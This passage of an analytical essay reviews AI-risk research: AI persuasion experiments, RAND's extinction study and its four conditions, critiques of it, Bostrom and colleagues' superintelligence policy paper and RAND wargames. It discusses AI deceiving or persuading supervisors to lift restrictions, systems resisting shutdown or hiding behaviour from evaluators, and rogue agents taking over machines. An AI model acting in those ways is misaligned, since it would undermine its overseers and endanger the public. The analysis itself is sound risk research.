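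Donating is an action and leaves the donor with less money, but people donate because they want to help, so it is a stretch to say they acted against their self-interest. The sums were also tiny. The firm's real fundraising had brought in £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each. An AI that can persuade someone to give an extra 14 pence may be no better than a canvasser at persuading them to give £36.

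Other experiments come closer to the prediction's wording. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues reported in 2025 that an AI model was better than paid human persuaders at steering quiz takers towards wrong answers. The quiz takers lost money as a result, so they acted against their own interests, but the human persuaders were ordinary online workers rather than trained persuaders. In a 2024 study of phishing, the use of fraudulent emails to get people to click a link, Fred Heiding and colleagues found that AI-written messages fooled 54% of recipients, the same share as messages written by human experts. The study had only about 100 participants, too few to detect a modest difference.

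Whether these cases count against the prediction depends on what Kapoor and Narayanan meant by acting against one's own interest. A quiz taker who believes a false answer, or an employee who clicks on a fake invoice, thinks the action is in their interest. The prediction already looks doubtful if it includes people who are deceived in this way. If it covers only people who can see that they will lose by what they do, almost nobody has tested it, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to approve a test with much at stake. Researchers could at least repeat the quiz with debaters or salespeople as the human persuaders and a larger prize for the right answer.

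Kapoor and Narayanan repeated both predictions unchanged in their September 2025 guide, before any of Hackenburg's experiments began. They also wrote that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold conversations with voters, but this use is not evidence that AI changed an election result.

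The version with deception is the relevant one for designing external limits, because an AI trying to persuade its supervisors to lift a restriction would have no reason to tell them the truth. The slowed-down AI suggests one possible safeguard. An organisation could restrict how much a system may write to its supervisors and how quickly, which would be an external limit of the kind Kapoor and Narayanan recommend. In the experiment, this reduced the AI's persuasiveness to about that of a coached debater, who still moved opinions by nearly ten points. The organisation would also need a second person, who had not taken part in the conversation, to approve any irreversible action.

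## RAND's study of whether AI could cause human extinction

Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon wrote *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025) for RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy during the Cold War. Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted what AI would be unable to do, but the RAND team started from human extinction and asked how an AI could cause it. They set out four conditions, one of which is that an AI trying to kill everyone would have to persuade or deceive people into helping it.

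### A hypothesis that one scenario could refute

Vermeer describes the project in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity," so a single convincing scenario would prove them wrong. They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for an AI to kill them all with any tools it might have.

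The RAND researchers defined extinction as the death of every human being, so a disaster that destroyed civilisation but left survivors did not count. They examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change (in the form of deliberate geoengineering) because people commonly regard these as threats to the species.

The RAND researchers also asked only whether an AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try. This avoids a long argument about what machines might want. If an AI would fail even when determined to cause extinction, analysts don't need to estimate how likely it is to try.

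### What they found

| Threat | Main obstacle to killing everyone | The authors' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Too few warheads for such a dispersed population | No plausible route to extinction |
| Pathogens | Some communities would isolate themselves | Unable to say how likely, unable to rule out |
| Geoengineering | Production on an industrial scale, hidden from monitors | A real extinction threat, but AI's part in it is unclear |

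Nine countries hold a little over 12,000 nuclear warheads. Vermeer writes that exploding all of them would probably not cause human extinction, even if an AI chose the targets to produce as much smoke as possible. The explosions would throw up less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. This conclusion depends on the size of the stockpile, which governments can change, and they held about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s.

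For pathogens, the calculation begins with the number of survivors. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. With a world population of 8.2 billion, the figures are:

| Share of people killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |
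| 99.99999% | 820 |

The table is a little too reassuring, because the survivors would be scattered. If 99.99% of people died, a city of a million would have about 100 left, with no working water supply or hospital. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND researchers' warning that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next catastrophe.

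But a disease can only kill people it reaches. If one person in 1,000 never caught it, 8.2 million would survive, however lethal it was. RAND therefore saw isolated communities as the main obstacle to extinction. An AI would have to find and kill those people after the collapse had begun, when the power stations and data centres it depended on would probably be failing.

The climate scenario was worse than the team expected. People could survive ordinary warming, if necessary by moving towards the poles, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. Vermeer estimates that releasing a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the world's annual output of plastic, would leave nowhere habitable.

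An industry of that size would be hard to hide. In 2018, scientists noticed from air measurements that somebody was releasing roughly 13,000 extra tonnes a year of a banned industrial gas, and they later traced about half of it to eastern China. Vermeer's scenario would need more than 10,000 times as much.

The authors called this scenario "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", according to The Sociable, but added that they could not see clearly how AI would be instrumental in it. A government could in principle do the same thing without AI, so the scenario is better evidence that extinction is possible than that AI makes it more likely. Still, it fits poorly with the article's subtitle, according to which a little maths will show extinction "wouldn't be that easy."

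RAND's researchers also acknowledged that a capable adversary might combine several methods. Assessing the three methods separately can understate that danger, because the survivors of a first disaster would be far fewer and have much less to protect them from a second.

### Four conditions to watch

Vermeer writes that an AI could cause human extinction only if it met all four conditions. Only the first column of this table comes from the study.

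| Condition | What people could watch | When an AI might not need it |
|---|---|---|
| It has the objective of causing extinction | Tests for hidden or hostile goals | Extinction is a side effect of something else |
| It controls the key physical systems | Which machines, plants and weapons AI can operate | People do the physical work |
| It can persuade people to help and conceal what it is doing | Persuasion experiments and tests for deception | It is strong enough to act openly |
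| It can keep going without people | How far power stations, chip factories and repairs run unattended | People stay alive and maintain it |

Nobody can list every possible attack, but an analyst can list a few conditions that many attacks share. A bank cannot anticipate every fraud, but most frauds have to move money out of an account, so the bank watches payments. In the same way, a government could track how much of the electricity supply runs without human workers, even if it had no idea what an AI might do once its power no longer depended on them.

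Some of the four conditions are closer to being met than others. Hackenburg and colleagues have already found an AI that is more persuasive than elite debaters in text conversations. Vermeer notes that developers have seen AI systems with some capacity for scheming. RAND warns in a paper on robotics that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI, though it expects robots to do more good than harm in most settings. The last condition looks furthest off, because AI depends on chip factories, power grids and the many people who repair them.

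According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most leading AI developers now evaluate new models for abilities that could help a system escape human control, but experts disagree about which combination of these abilities would be enough. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the same report as finding that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. Axios adds that AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously, in ways that resemble what people fear.

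The probabilities of the four conditions can be multiplied together only if the conditions are independent. In that case, if each has a 10% chance of being met by some date, the chance that all four are met is 1 in 10,000. But if one advance in AI would bring about all four at once, the chance is 10%, a thousand times higher. Robots that could run a power station unattended would help meet at least two of the conditions. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also reject a single formula that multiplies such factors, because different routes to disaster depend on different factors.

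The first condition is the only one that concerns an objective rather than a capability. The team had decided not to ask whether an AI would try to cause extinction, but they returned to the question because they concluded that none of their three scenarios could happen by accident.

That may be right about those scenarios, but a species can go extinct without anyone intending it. North America once had billions of passenger pigeons. Hunters killed them in huge numbers for meat and money, settlers cleared their forests, and the last known bird died in a zoo in 1914. People are much better than pigeons at noticing and avoiding threats, so the comparison is limited, but it suggests that an evaluator should look for any goal whose pursuit would leave people unable to survive, as well as for an explicit wish to kill them.

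### The Existential Risk Observatory's reply

In June 2025, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that works on threats to humanity's survival, published a reply criticizing RAND for giving no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three known means. It argued that RAND's researchers had tried to predict what something vastly smarter than themselves would do.

The complaint about prediction is only partly fair. RAND asked what would happen if an AI chose nuclear weapons, without forecasting that it would, and a warhead destroys the same area whether a person or a superintelligence launches it. But the pathogen scenario depends on judgments about what a cleverer attacker could do. When RAND's researchers say that isolated communities would be hard to reach, they mean that they could not think of a reliable way to do it.

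The Observatory has a stronger argument about the list of means, even though it offered no fourth weapon. A similar list from 1930 would have had no useful entry for nuclear weapons, because nobody had yet discovered fission. By the end of 1945, nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities. However, turning the discovery into a bomb took the United States years and more than 100,000 workers. People watching RAND's second condition would have some chance of noticing a new weapon that needed anything like that effort, but much less chance of noticing one that a small laboratory could make.

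The Observatory's most important objection was that an AI need not kill everyone to take control. It gave the example of the Netherlands, which surrendered after the Germans bombed Rotterdam in May 1940. By the Observatory's count, the bombing killed 1,150 of the country's nine million people, or about one in 8,000. The Observatory argued that once in control, an AI could cause extinction by any method and over any length of time.

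Counting only the deaths from the bombing of Rotterdam understates the losses and pressure that led the Netherlands to surrender. German troops had already been fighting in the country for four days, more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers died in the campaign, and Germany threatened to bomb other cities. Even with these soldiers included, the deaths come to well under a tenth of one percent of the population. The occupation ended after five years, when Allied armies arrived from outside, but in a worldwide loss of control there would be nobody outside to intervene.

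The Dutch case also shows a weakness in RAND's fourth condition. Dutch workers kept the trains and power stations running under the occupation. An AI that ruled people instead of killing them would still have people to maintain it, and could spend decades building machines to replace them. It would not need to survive without people until late in that process, and by then nobody might be able to respond to the warning.

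RAND can answer that its question was about extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from irreversible collapse and from permanent disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but can never regain control of their future. They argue that each step towards any of these outcomes needs its own evidence. The Observatory's step from control to extinction therefore needs separate evidence, since an AI with complete control might have no reason to kill anybody.

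But policymakers have good reason to prevent all three outcomes. People who give public estimates often don't specify which one they mean. Axios reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%. It also reports that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the loss of control over society. RAND's finding that extinction would be very difficult to cause is compatible with a high estimate that includes loss of control.

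### What known means can and cannot prove

An analysis of known methods can set a lower bound on the risk, because one workable method is enough to establish a danger. If every known method would fail, that bound is zero, but the risk from methods nobody has thought of could still be at any level.

If RAND's chemistry and climate estimates are correct, its worrying result about geoengineering is harder to overturn than its reassuring one about nuclear weapons. The study can still help a government with a limited budget, because it shows that reaching isolated people is the main obstacle to extinction in the pathogen scenario, and that pandemic surveillance would give people more time to isolate themselves.

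A threat is much harder to deal with when nobody specifies its means. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares worry about hypothetical systems far more capable than any that exist, and they consider disaster "horribly straightforward," according to Lawfare's review of their book. No study of particular weapons could change the mind of someone who holds this view, because such a system could always use a different weapon.

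Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) took up this complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, after critics told them that their own work would destroy the world. They published the essay on the website of Mechanize, their AI company, which gives them an interest in the answer. One reader objected that empirical evidence should not be the only kind that counts. That is right, since a good argument can justify concern about something nobody has seen, but it does not settle the matter. History cannot settle it either. *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review, notes that the Earth has had catastrophes that might kill everyone if they happened now, but none involved a machine.

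Evidence counts against a claim only if it would be less likely were the claim true. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a system is dangerous, and tests it for deception. A safe system would pass 99% of the time and a dangerous one 30% of the time. If the system passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.99) ≈ 7%

If a dangerous system would also be clever enough to pass 99% of the time, the estimate stays at 20% no matter how many tests a system passes. This second case always applies to an adversary of unlimited ability. Tests are informative only if testers run them before systems reach that stage and state beforehand what a dangerous system would get wrong.

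People who fear that AI could cause human extinction by unspecified means can make testable predictions without naming a weapon. They could predict, for example, that more capable systems will more often resist being switched off or hide what they are doing from evaluators. If this behaviour instead became rarer over several years as systems improved, in tests they could not easily recognise as tests, that would be evidence against the prediction. It should reduce concern about later systems, though it wouldn't prove them safe.

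RAND's hypothesis has the advantage here because RAND said in advance what would refute it, but the word "conclusively" weakens this advantage. RAND could not rule out the pathogen scenario, yet did not count it as a refutation. A sceptic could defend the hypothesis by dismissing almost any future scenario as inconclusive.

Some precautions can be taken without knowing how AI might cause harm. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in a RAND exercise prioritized more resilient infrastructure and a response plan made before the crisis.

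### Why RAND rejects a shutdown

Vermeer grants that extinction is possible but argues against shutting AI down as a precaution. He writes that a shutdown makes sense only if people don't care much about the benefits of AI, and they do. He would not give up those benefits to avoid "a potential but highly uncertain catastrophe", even extinction.

This does not follow from the scenarios. The team studied whether extinction was possible, but did not estimate how likely it was or how much a shutdown would reduce the risk, and the three scenarios do not cover the benefits of AI. Suppose a one-year halt meant losing benefits equal to a million lives. Counting only the 8.2 billion people now alive, the halt would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than about 0.012 percentage points. Vermeer says forecasters often put the risk from AI by 2100 at between 0 and 10%. If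 the risk were 10%, the halt would need to remove only a little more than a thousandth of it to be worthwhile, whereas if the risk were zero, there would be nothing to gain from a halt.

Vermeer distrusts such forecasts as a basis for policy, and with stakes this large, a tiny error in the probability can reverse the answer. But the possibility of such an error is a reason to doubt any firm conclusion, including his. He rejects a shutdown based on a separate judgment that the benefits are large and the danger is too uncertain to justify losing them. That view is reasonable, but so is disagreeing with it, even for someone who accepts every finding in the study.

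*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which MIRI researchers published the same month, reaches the opposite conclusion. It considers several paths for AI development and finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all except "Off Switch and Halt", in which governments build the ability to stop dangerous AI work and then use it. The researchers start from the belief that the present course carries an unacceptably high risk of extinction, which RAND's scenarios neither support nor refute.

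Vermeer's other recommendations are more closely tied to the findings. He proposes fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance, which would help whether the attacker was an AI or a person. He also supports AI safety research because it would reduce smaller and more certain harms as well. RAND has since written that the risk of AI misbehaving will become a normal part of life for businesses and governments. The Observatory therefore unfairly describes RAND's approach as "wait and see", though these measures mostly protect against the means of extinction that RAND examined.

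The four conditions also support part of what MIRI wants, because monitoring them is of little use unless somebody can act when an AI comes close to meeting them all. A government could prepare to halt the most dangerous work, and agree with other governments on when to do so, without giving up any of the benefits of AI in the meantime. It would still have to set the trigger for a halt early enough to work even if a system was trying to hide its progress.

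## Policy made for an assumed superintelligence: principles, scenarios and exercises

RAND's extinction study examined whether AI could cause human extinction. Other analysts take very capable AI as given and ask what governments should do about it. They don't have to defend a forecast, but they still have to decide what the assumed system can do, and their advice depends on that decision.

### Directions instead of policies

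In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) assume that superintelligence will arrive this century. They picture cheap machines that can do almost all human work, including research, and economic growth that becomes several orders of magnitude faster. They don't claim to have shown that any of this is plausible, and they invite sceptics to treat the paper as an intellectual exercise.

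The paper asks how superintelligence should change a person's priorities, whatever those priorities are now. It does not try to settle disagreements about what policy is for. Suppose someone gives economic equality a weight of X today. The paper looks for a simple rule, f(X), for the weight they should give it once superintelligence is on the way. A socialist and a libertarian start with different values of X and may still disagree afterwards, but the rule might shift both values in the same direction. Bostrom and his co-authors call this a "vector field", the mathematical name for a map with an arrow at every point, like a wind chart.

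They sort their conclusions under four headings. The table gives one example of each.

| Heading | Assumed circumstance | What deserves more weight than today |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Somebody may invent a cheap way to destroy humanity | Being able to take drastic measures in time, such as global surveillance |
| Allocation | Wealth and power may suddenly change hands | Continuity, so that the shift is no larger than necessary |
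| Population | Digital minds may copy themselves very quickly | Coordinated limits on creating new minds |
| Process | Events may move faster than treaties | Governments that can decide quickly, or can slow AI down |

If digital minds could vote, one of them could make a million copies of itself before an election. A democracy would then have to deny some persons the vote, restrict copying, or give more votes to anyone who could afford more copies.

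### Two inferences

The paper argues that if the world became enormously wealthy, a small amount of generosity would be enough to give everyone a good income. Giving every person on Earth $40,000 a year would cost about $300 trillion, nearly four times what the world economy produced in 2017. If the economy grew 75-fold, the same payment would take only 5% of output. World output per person has been doubling about every 35 years. At that rate, 75-fold growth would take more than two centuries, but superintelligence might bring it much sooner.

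In such a world, whether the rich gave away 5% or nothing would matter enormously, and far more than whether they gave 5% or 10%. Bostrom and colleagues therefore conclude that policymakers should worry less about raising average generosity and more about making sure it doesn't end up at zero. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the symbol mathematicians use for a very small quantity.

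For example, suppose one arrangement gives a 50% chance that a future government will share 20% of its wealth and a 50% chance that it will share nothing, while another guarantees 5%. The first shares twice as much on average, and in a poor world it might be the better bet. After the economy expands 75-fold, the guaranteed 5% is enough to pay everybody's income, but the first arrangement still has a 50% chance of paying nothing.

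For this argument, growth only has to pass a certain level. The conclusion is the same whether the economy grows a hundredfold or a millionfold, so the lack of an upper bound is less of a problem here than in cost-benefit analysis. But the argument applies only to goals that a limited amount of money can satisfy, such as a basic income. It doesn't apply to owning a house on a particular beach, because there will never be enough of them. The argument also requires the people who control the wealth to share some of it. The paper suggests spreading power among many actors, or ensuring that any dominant one is at least slightly generous, but leaves open how to do either.

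The other argument starts from shared risk. The paper gives the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If building superintelligence might kill everyone, she bears that risk along with the developers, so in fairness she should also get a share of the benefits if things go well. Courts usually make people pay for harm after it happens, but here nobody would be left to pay or be paid, so any compensation has to be for the risk itself.

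Suppose the risk is 1% and fair compensation for a death is $1 million, less than a tenth of the value that American regulators use. Each person would then be owed $10,000, which comes to $82 trillion worldwide. No developer could pay that in advance, but an economy 75 times as large as today's could pay it easily.

The paper acknowledges that this argument persuades only people who accept its norm of fairness. A stricter critic could object that compensating people for a risk does not mean they consented to it, and that if the risk is large enough, nobody should impose it, whatever the compensation. Because the paper takes superintelligence as given, it says more about sharing the risk than about whether anyone may create superintelligence.

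### When the arrows point in opposite directions

The paper recommends both fast progress and caution. It also recommends making it possible for somebody to take control in an emergency while preventing power from becoming needlessly concentrated. These aims conflict, and the paper doesn't specify how far to pursue each one, so an official deciding whether to support a pause would find reasons on both sides and no way to weigh them. Bostrom and his co-authors leave concrete proposals to further research.

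They also imagine an AI with one nearly unlimited ability, a "super-persuader" that can talk almost anyone into almost anything, and infer that a person's consent should perhaps count only if a qualified AI adviser was helping them. The AI that Hackenburg and colleagues tested was much weaker, since most of its effect on opinions faded within months. But the recommendation doesn't depend on an irresistible persuader, because a machine that is merely better than a good salesman is already a reason to require independent advice before someone signs away their house.

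Nordmann complained about writers who begin with a hypothetical and then treat it as fact. Bostrom and his co-authors mostly make clear that superintelligence is an assumption, though in a footnote they advise scholars and philanthropists to invest more in understanding the possibilities for world government. They are recommending action now, and the strength of that recommendation depends on how likely the assumption is.

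### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND's exercises are much more specific, because they ask people to respond to a particular crisis. RAND first used the "Day After" method to study nuclear proliferation. Its *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a 1995 exercise about a conflict with Iran. Researchers ran the exercise six times in five months, refining it as they went.

In the AGI version, 10 to 16 people meet for two hours. They often play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in an emergency. An expert briefs them on a crisis, and they discuss what to do. They then get a second briefing, in which the crisis has usually worsened. Girven, who helps run the exercises, describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". He counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in the first year or so.

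*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior government officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. In the scenario, people misuse AI models to create new biological threats. One AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to get similar weapons.

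The participants found it hard to judge whether AI merely helps people who could already make such weapons or changes the threat completely, and whether to restrict the models or go after the people likely to misuse them. Their advice depended on these judgments. Better biological surveillance and early warning topped their list of missing capabilities. They also wanted ways to monitor the spread of these weapons, and stronger intelligence and counterintelligence. Shenk and his co-authors suggest that the government develop these capabilities, along with "playbooks", or plans for using them.

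### The stipulated ability is a bound

The Viral Uplift scenario assumes that AI can help people make viruses. This bounding assumption makes the discussion possible, because health officials know what to do about a virus, even a new one, but nobody could have a useful two-hour discussion about an adversary that can do anything.

Other scenarios in the series assume different abilities. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter commentary, describes one in which China has an AI system that finds and repairs software flaws, so American spies suddenly lose access to Chinese networks. In Robot Insurgency, which Smith and colleagues reported on in 2025, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

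| Scenario | What AI can do | What players said they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Viral Uplift | Help people create new viruses | Biological surveillance and early warning |
| Cyber Surprise | Find and repair software flaws at great speed | Reliable intelligence about the rival system |
| Robot Insurgency | Spread through networks and take over machines | Fast attribution, resilient infrastructure and a plan |

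The designers' stipulations largely determined what the players lacked. According to Smith and colleagues, the exercises are set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that technology and geopolitics are otherwise much as they are today. A system that could design a virus might also be able to help design a vaccine or fake a laboratory's data, but players need not consider either possibility unless the scenario includes it.

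The limits on the adversary were loosest in the second half of Robot Insurgency, when the agents had spread everywhere and their goals were unknown. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. Their ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, but they put more emphasis on what the government should have done beforehand. Even this adversary was far from unlimited, and few of the exercises seem to involve superintelligence as researchers use the term. Tsunami, a separate RAND game about relations between states, defines AGI as roughly equal to people in most domains (RAND, *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami*, 2025).

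The agreement of 119 people is good evidence of what officials would wish they had in a pandemic, but not that AI will cause one or that surveillance would stop it. Whether AI will cause a pandemic is at least partly open to investigation. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) reports that language models can already give meaningful technical guidance throughout the process of engineering a pathogen, so the assumed ability extends one that already exists.

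Smith and colleagues plan to run the exercise again and give some groups a capability that earlier players wished for, such as fast attribution of a cyberattack. This should show whether officials use their time better when they have that capability. But the designers will have to decide how well it works against the imagined attacker, and that decision could determine the result.

### Robust decision making and regret

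A government has to prepare for several of these scenarios at once. In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), vice president Jim Mitre warns against concentrating on one problem and neglecting the others. A crash programme to build AGI first might provoke China into racing, while a moratorium might prevent a rogue AI but let China get ahead.

In 2003, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND proposed a method for such problems called *robust decision making*. Analysts start with a policy and use a computer model to see how it performs in hundreds or thousands of different futures. They work out what the futures where it fails have in common, change the policy to deal with them, and test it again. The goal is a policy that does reasonably well in most futures, even if it is not the best in any. The usual approach is instead to agree on a forecast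 and then look for the best policy.

Lempert and his colleagues later used the method with a water agency east of Los Angeles. The agency's plan did badly mainly in futures where the climate became drier, imported supplies shrank and less rain than expected soaked into the ground. The agency could then watch for those conditions and prepare extra measures for them.

One way to measure a policy's robustness is by its *regret*, which is how much more it loses in a given future than the best policy for that future would have lost. The *minimax regret* rule picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest, without using probabilities. Here is an invented example with three policies and two futures. Each cell shows the loss, with the regret in brackets.

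| Policy | Modest AI | Strong AI | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause AI | 30 (30) | 30 (5) | 30 |
| Build resilience | 10 (10) | 25 (0) | **10** |
| No action | 0 (0) | 50 (25) | 25 |

The analyst chooses resilience because it is never more than 10 worse than the best policy. The analyst might then add a third future with either a hostile superintelligence, against which a pause is the only good protection, or a benign one, whose enormous benefits a pause would delay.

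| Policy | Hostile ASI | Largest regret with hostile ASI added | Benign ASI | Largest regret with benign ASI added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause AI | 30 (0) | **30** | 90 (90) | 90 |
| Build resilience | 70 (40) | 40 | 40 (40) | 40 |
| No action | 100 (70) | 70 | 0 (0) | **25** |

The analyst's choice of the third future decides the policy, because the figures for modest and strong AI are the same either way. The pause comes out best if that future is the hostile system, and doing nothing does if it is the benign one.

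Minimax regret counts every listed future in full, however unlikely it is. An analyst who used probabilities, and thought modest and strong AI equally likely, would stay with resilience unless the chance of a hostile superintelligence was above about 24%. An analyst using minimax regret would switch to the pause even if that chance was one in a billion.

When the list includes both extremes, the result depends on how extreme they are. In this example, resilience wins again, with a largest regret of 40. If a hostile superintelligence would cause a loss of 700 under resilience and 1,000 under no action, the pause wins. If the losses from a benign one were ten times larger instead, doing nothing would win. An analyst who can make either extreme as large as they like can therefore get any of the three answers, even though including both might seem fairer.

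People who use robust decision making seldom apply the minimax rule mechanically. They would more likely tell the government that resilience does well unless a hostile superintelligence appears, and let officials judge how seriously to take that possibility. This is more honest than giving a single answer, and it shows officials which assumption their choice depends on. But the analysts would still need a model to estimate how well resilience works against such a system. The water agency had hydrologists who could estimate how much rain soaks into the ground, whereas the loss of 70 under resilience in the invented table had no model or evidence behind it.

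### Does planning for superintelligence distract from present harms?

In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, O'Shaughnessy (2023) warned that concern about superintelligence could divert attention from problems such as privacy, discrimination and unreliable products. He also feared that governments would use this concern to justify costly measures, and that it would move decisions into national security forums where civil society groups are not represented.

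His main example was a set of voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated with AI companies that year. They applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so the companies committed to little regarding the products they were already selling. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had likewise proposed to Congress a licensing scheme for future systems while avoiding difficult questions about existing ones. In O'Shaughnessy's account, talk of superintelligence served the companies' interests.

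Part of O'Shaughnessy's essay is out of date. He thought that rising costs and a shortage of good training text might slow AI down, but Kirgis and colleagues found that by 2026 AI agents could run hundreds of research experiments with almost no human help. Governments have more reason to plan for very capable AI than they did in 2023. His point about priorities does not depend on his forecast, though, because officials still have limited time.

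It is harder to tell how much crowding out happens. In the nanotechnology debate, regulators dealt with particles while others argued about grey goo. The EU's AI Act covers both hiring software and the most powerful models. These cases suggest that governments can work on both kinds of problem, though they don't show that present harms got enough attention.

RAND's exercises partly support the worry about who gets a say, since many of them cast officials and analysts as security advisers. But RAND has also run 26 games on economic and social disruption that included business and civil society leaders. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* reports that players feared jobs would disappear too fast for retraining programmes to keep up, and that income tax revenue would fall just as demand for public spending rose. These fears resemble the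 economic harms that O'Shaughnessy wanted governments to discuss.

### Measures that help in every scenario

A common reply to the objection is that some measures are worth taking whatever AI turns out to be. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course AI development takes, rather than on winning a race or slowing development down. They recommend making the AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast about the paper, Mueller says that most of the argument doesn't depend on any one definition of AGI.

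Players in Robot Insurgency looked for similar measures. They disagreed about whether to confront China or cooperate with it, because the answer depended on who had launched the attack. But they identified some "no-regret" responses that made sense in any case, such as strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure.

Another approach is to look for recommendations that recur across different scenarios. The report on economic disruption recommends that governments learn to evaluate advanced AI systems without relying on the companies. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, about a foreign campaign to exploit public anger over AI, also recommends giving the government a better view of AI development. The agreement is encouraging, but the same organisation designed both sets of games and used the same method.

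Biological surveillance, the Viral Uplift players' first choice, is a good test case for the reply. Suppose a programme to sequence genetic material from sewage and hospital patients costs $1 billion a year. Suppose also that, even without help from AI, there is a 2% chance each year of a natural pandemic that costs $10 trillion. The expected loss is $200 billion a year, so the programme pays for itself if it reduces that loss by 0.5%. That seems achievable. If infections double every three days, a warning a week earlier reaches officials when there are only a fifth as many cases, but this helps only if they act on it.

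Surveillance would also help if AI let more people make viruses, provided that the programme could recognise an unfamiliar one. A cleverer attacker could reduce its value by releasing the virus in 100 cities at once instead of one. The outbreak would then start about 20 days further along, nearly three times the week that surveillance gained. Surveillance would not help against a hostile system that attacked by some other means.

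Surveillance therefore does not help in every scenario, but natural pandemics alone probably justify its cost. This partly answers O'Shaughnessy's objection, since a programme that protects people from ordinary diseases hardly distracts from present harms. A health ministry could have justified the programme without thinking about AI, so the exercise is more useful for deciding what kind of surveillance to buy. Tests for a list of known diseases are cheaper and would catch many natural outbreaks, but they could miss a virus designed with AI, whereas sequencing everything in a sample might find it.

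Even a measure like this is not strictly "no-regret". In the invented example, resilience has a regret of 10 if AI turns out modest, because the money would have done more good elsewhere. A government that spends $1 billion on sequencing cannot spend it on checking whether the software in its hospitals and benefit offices treats people fairly.
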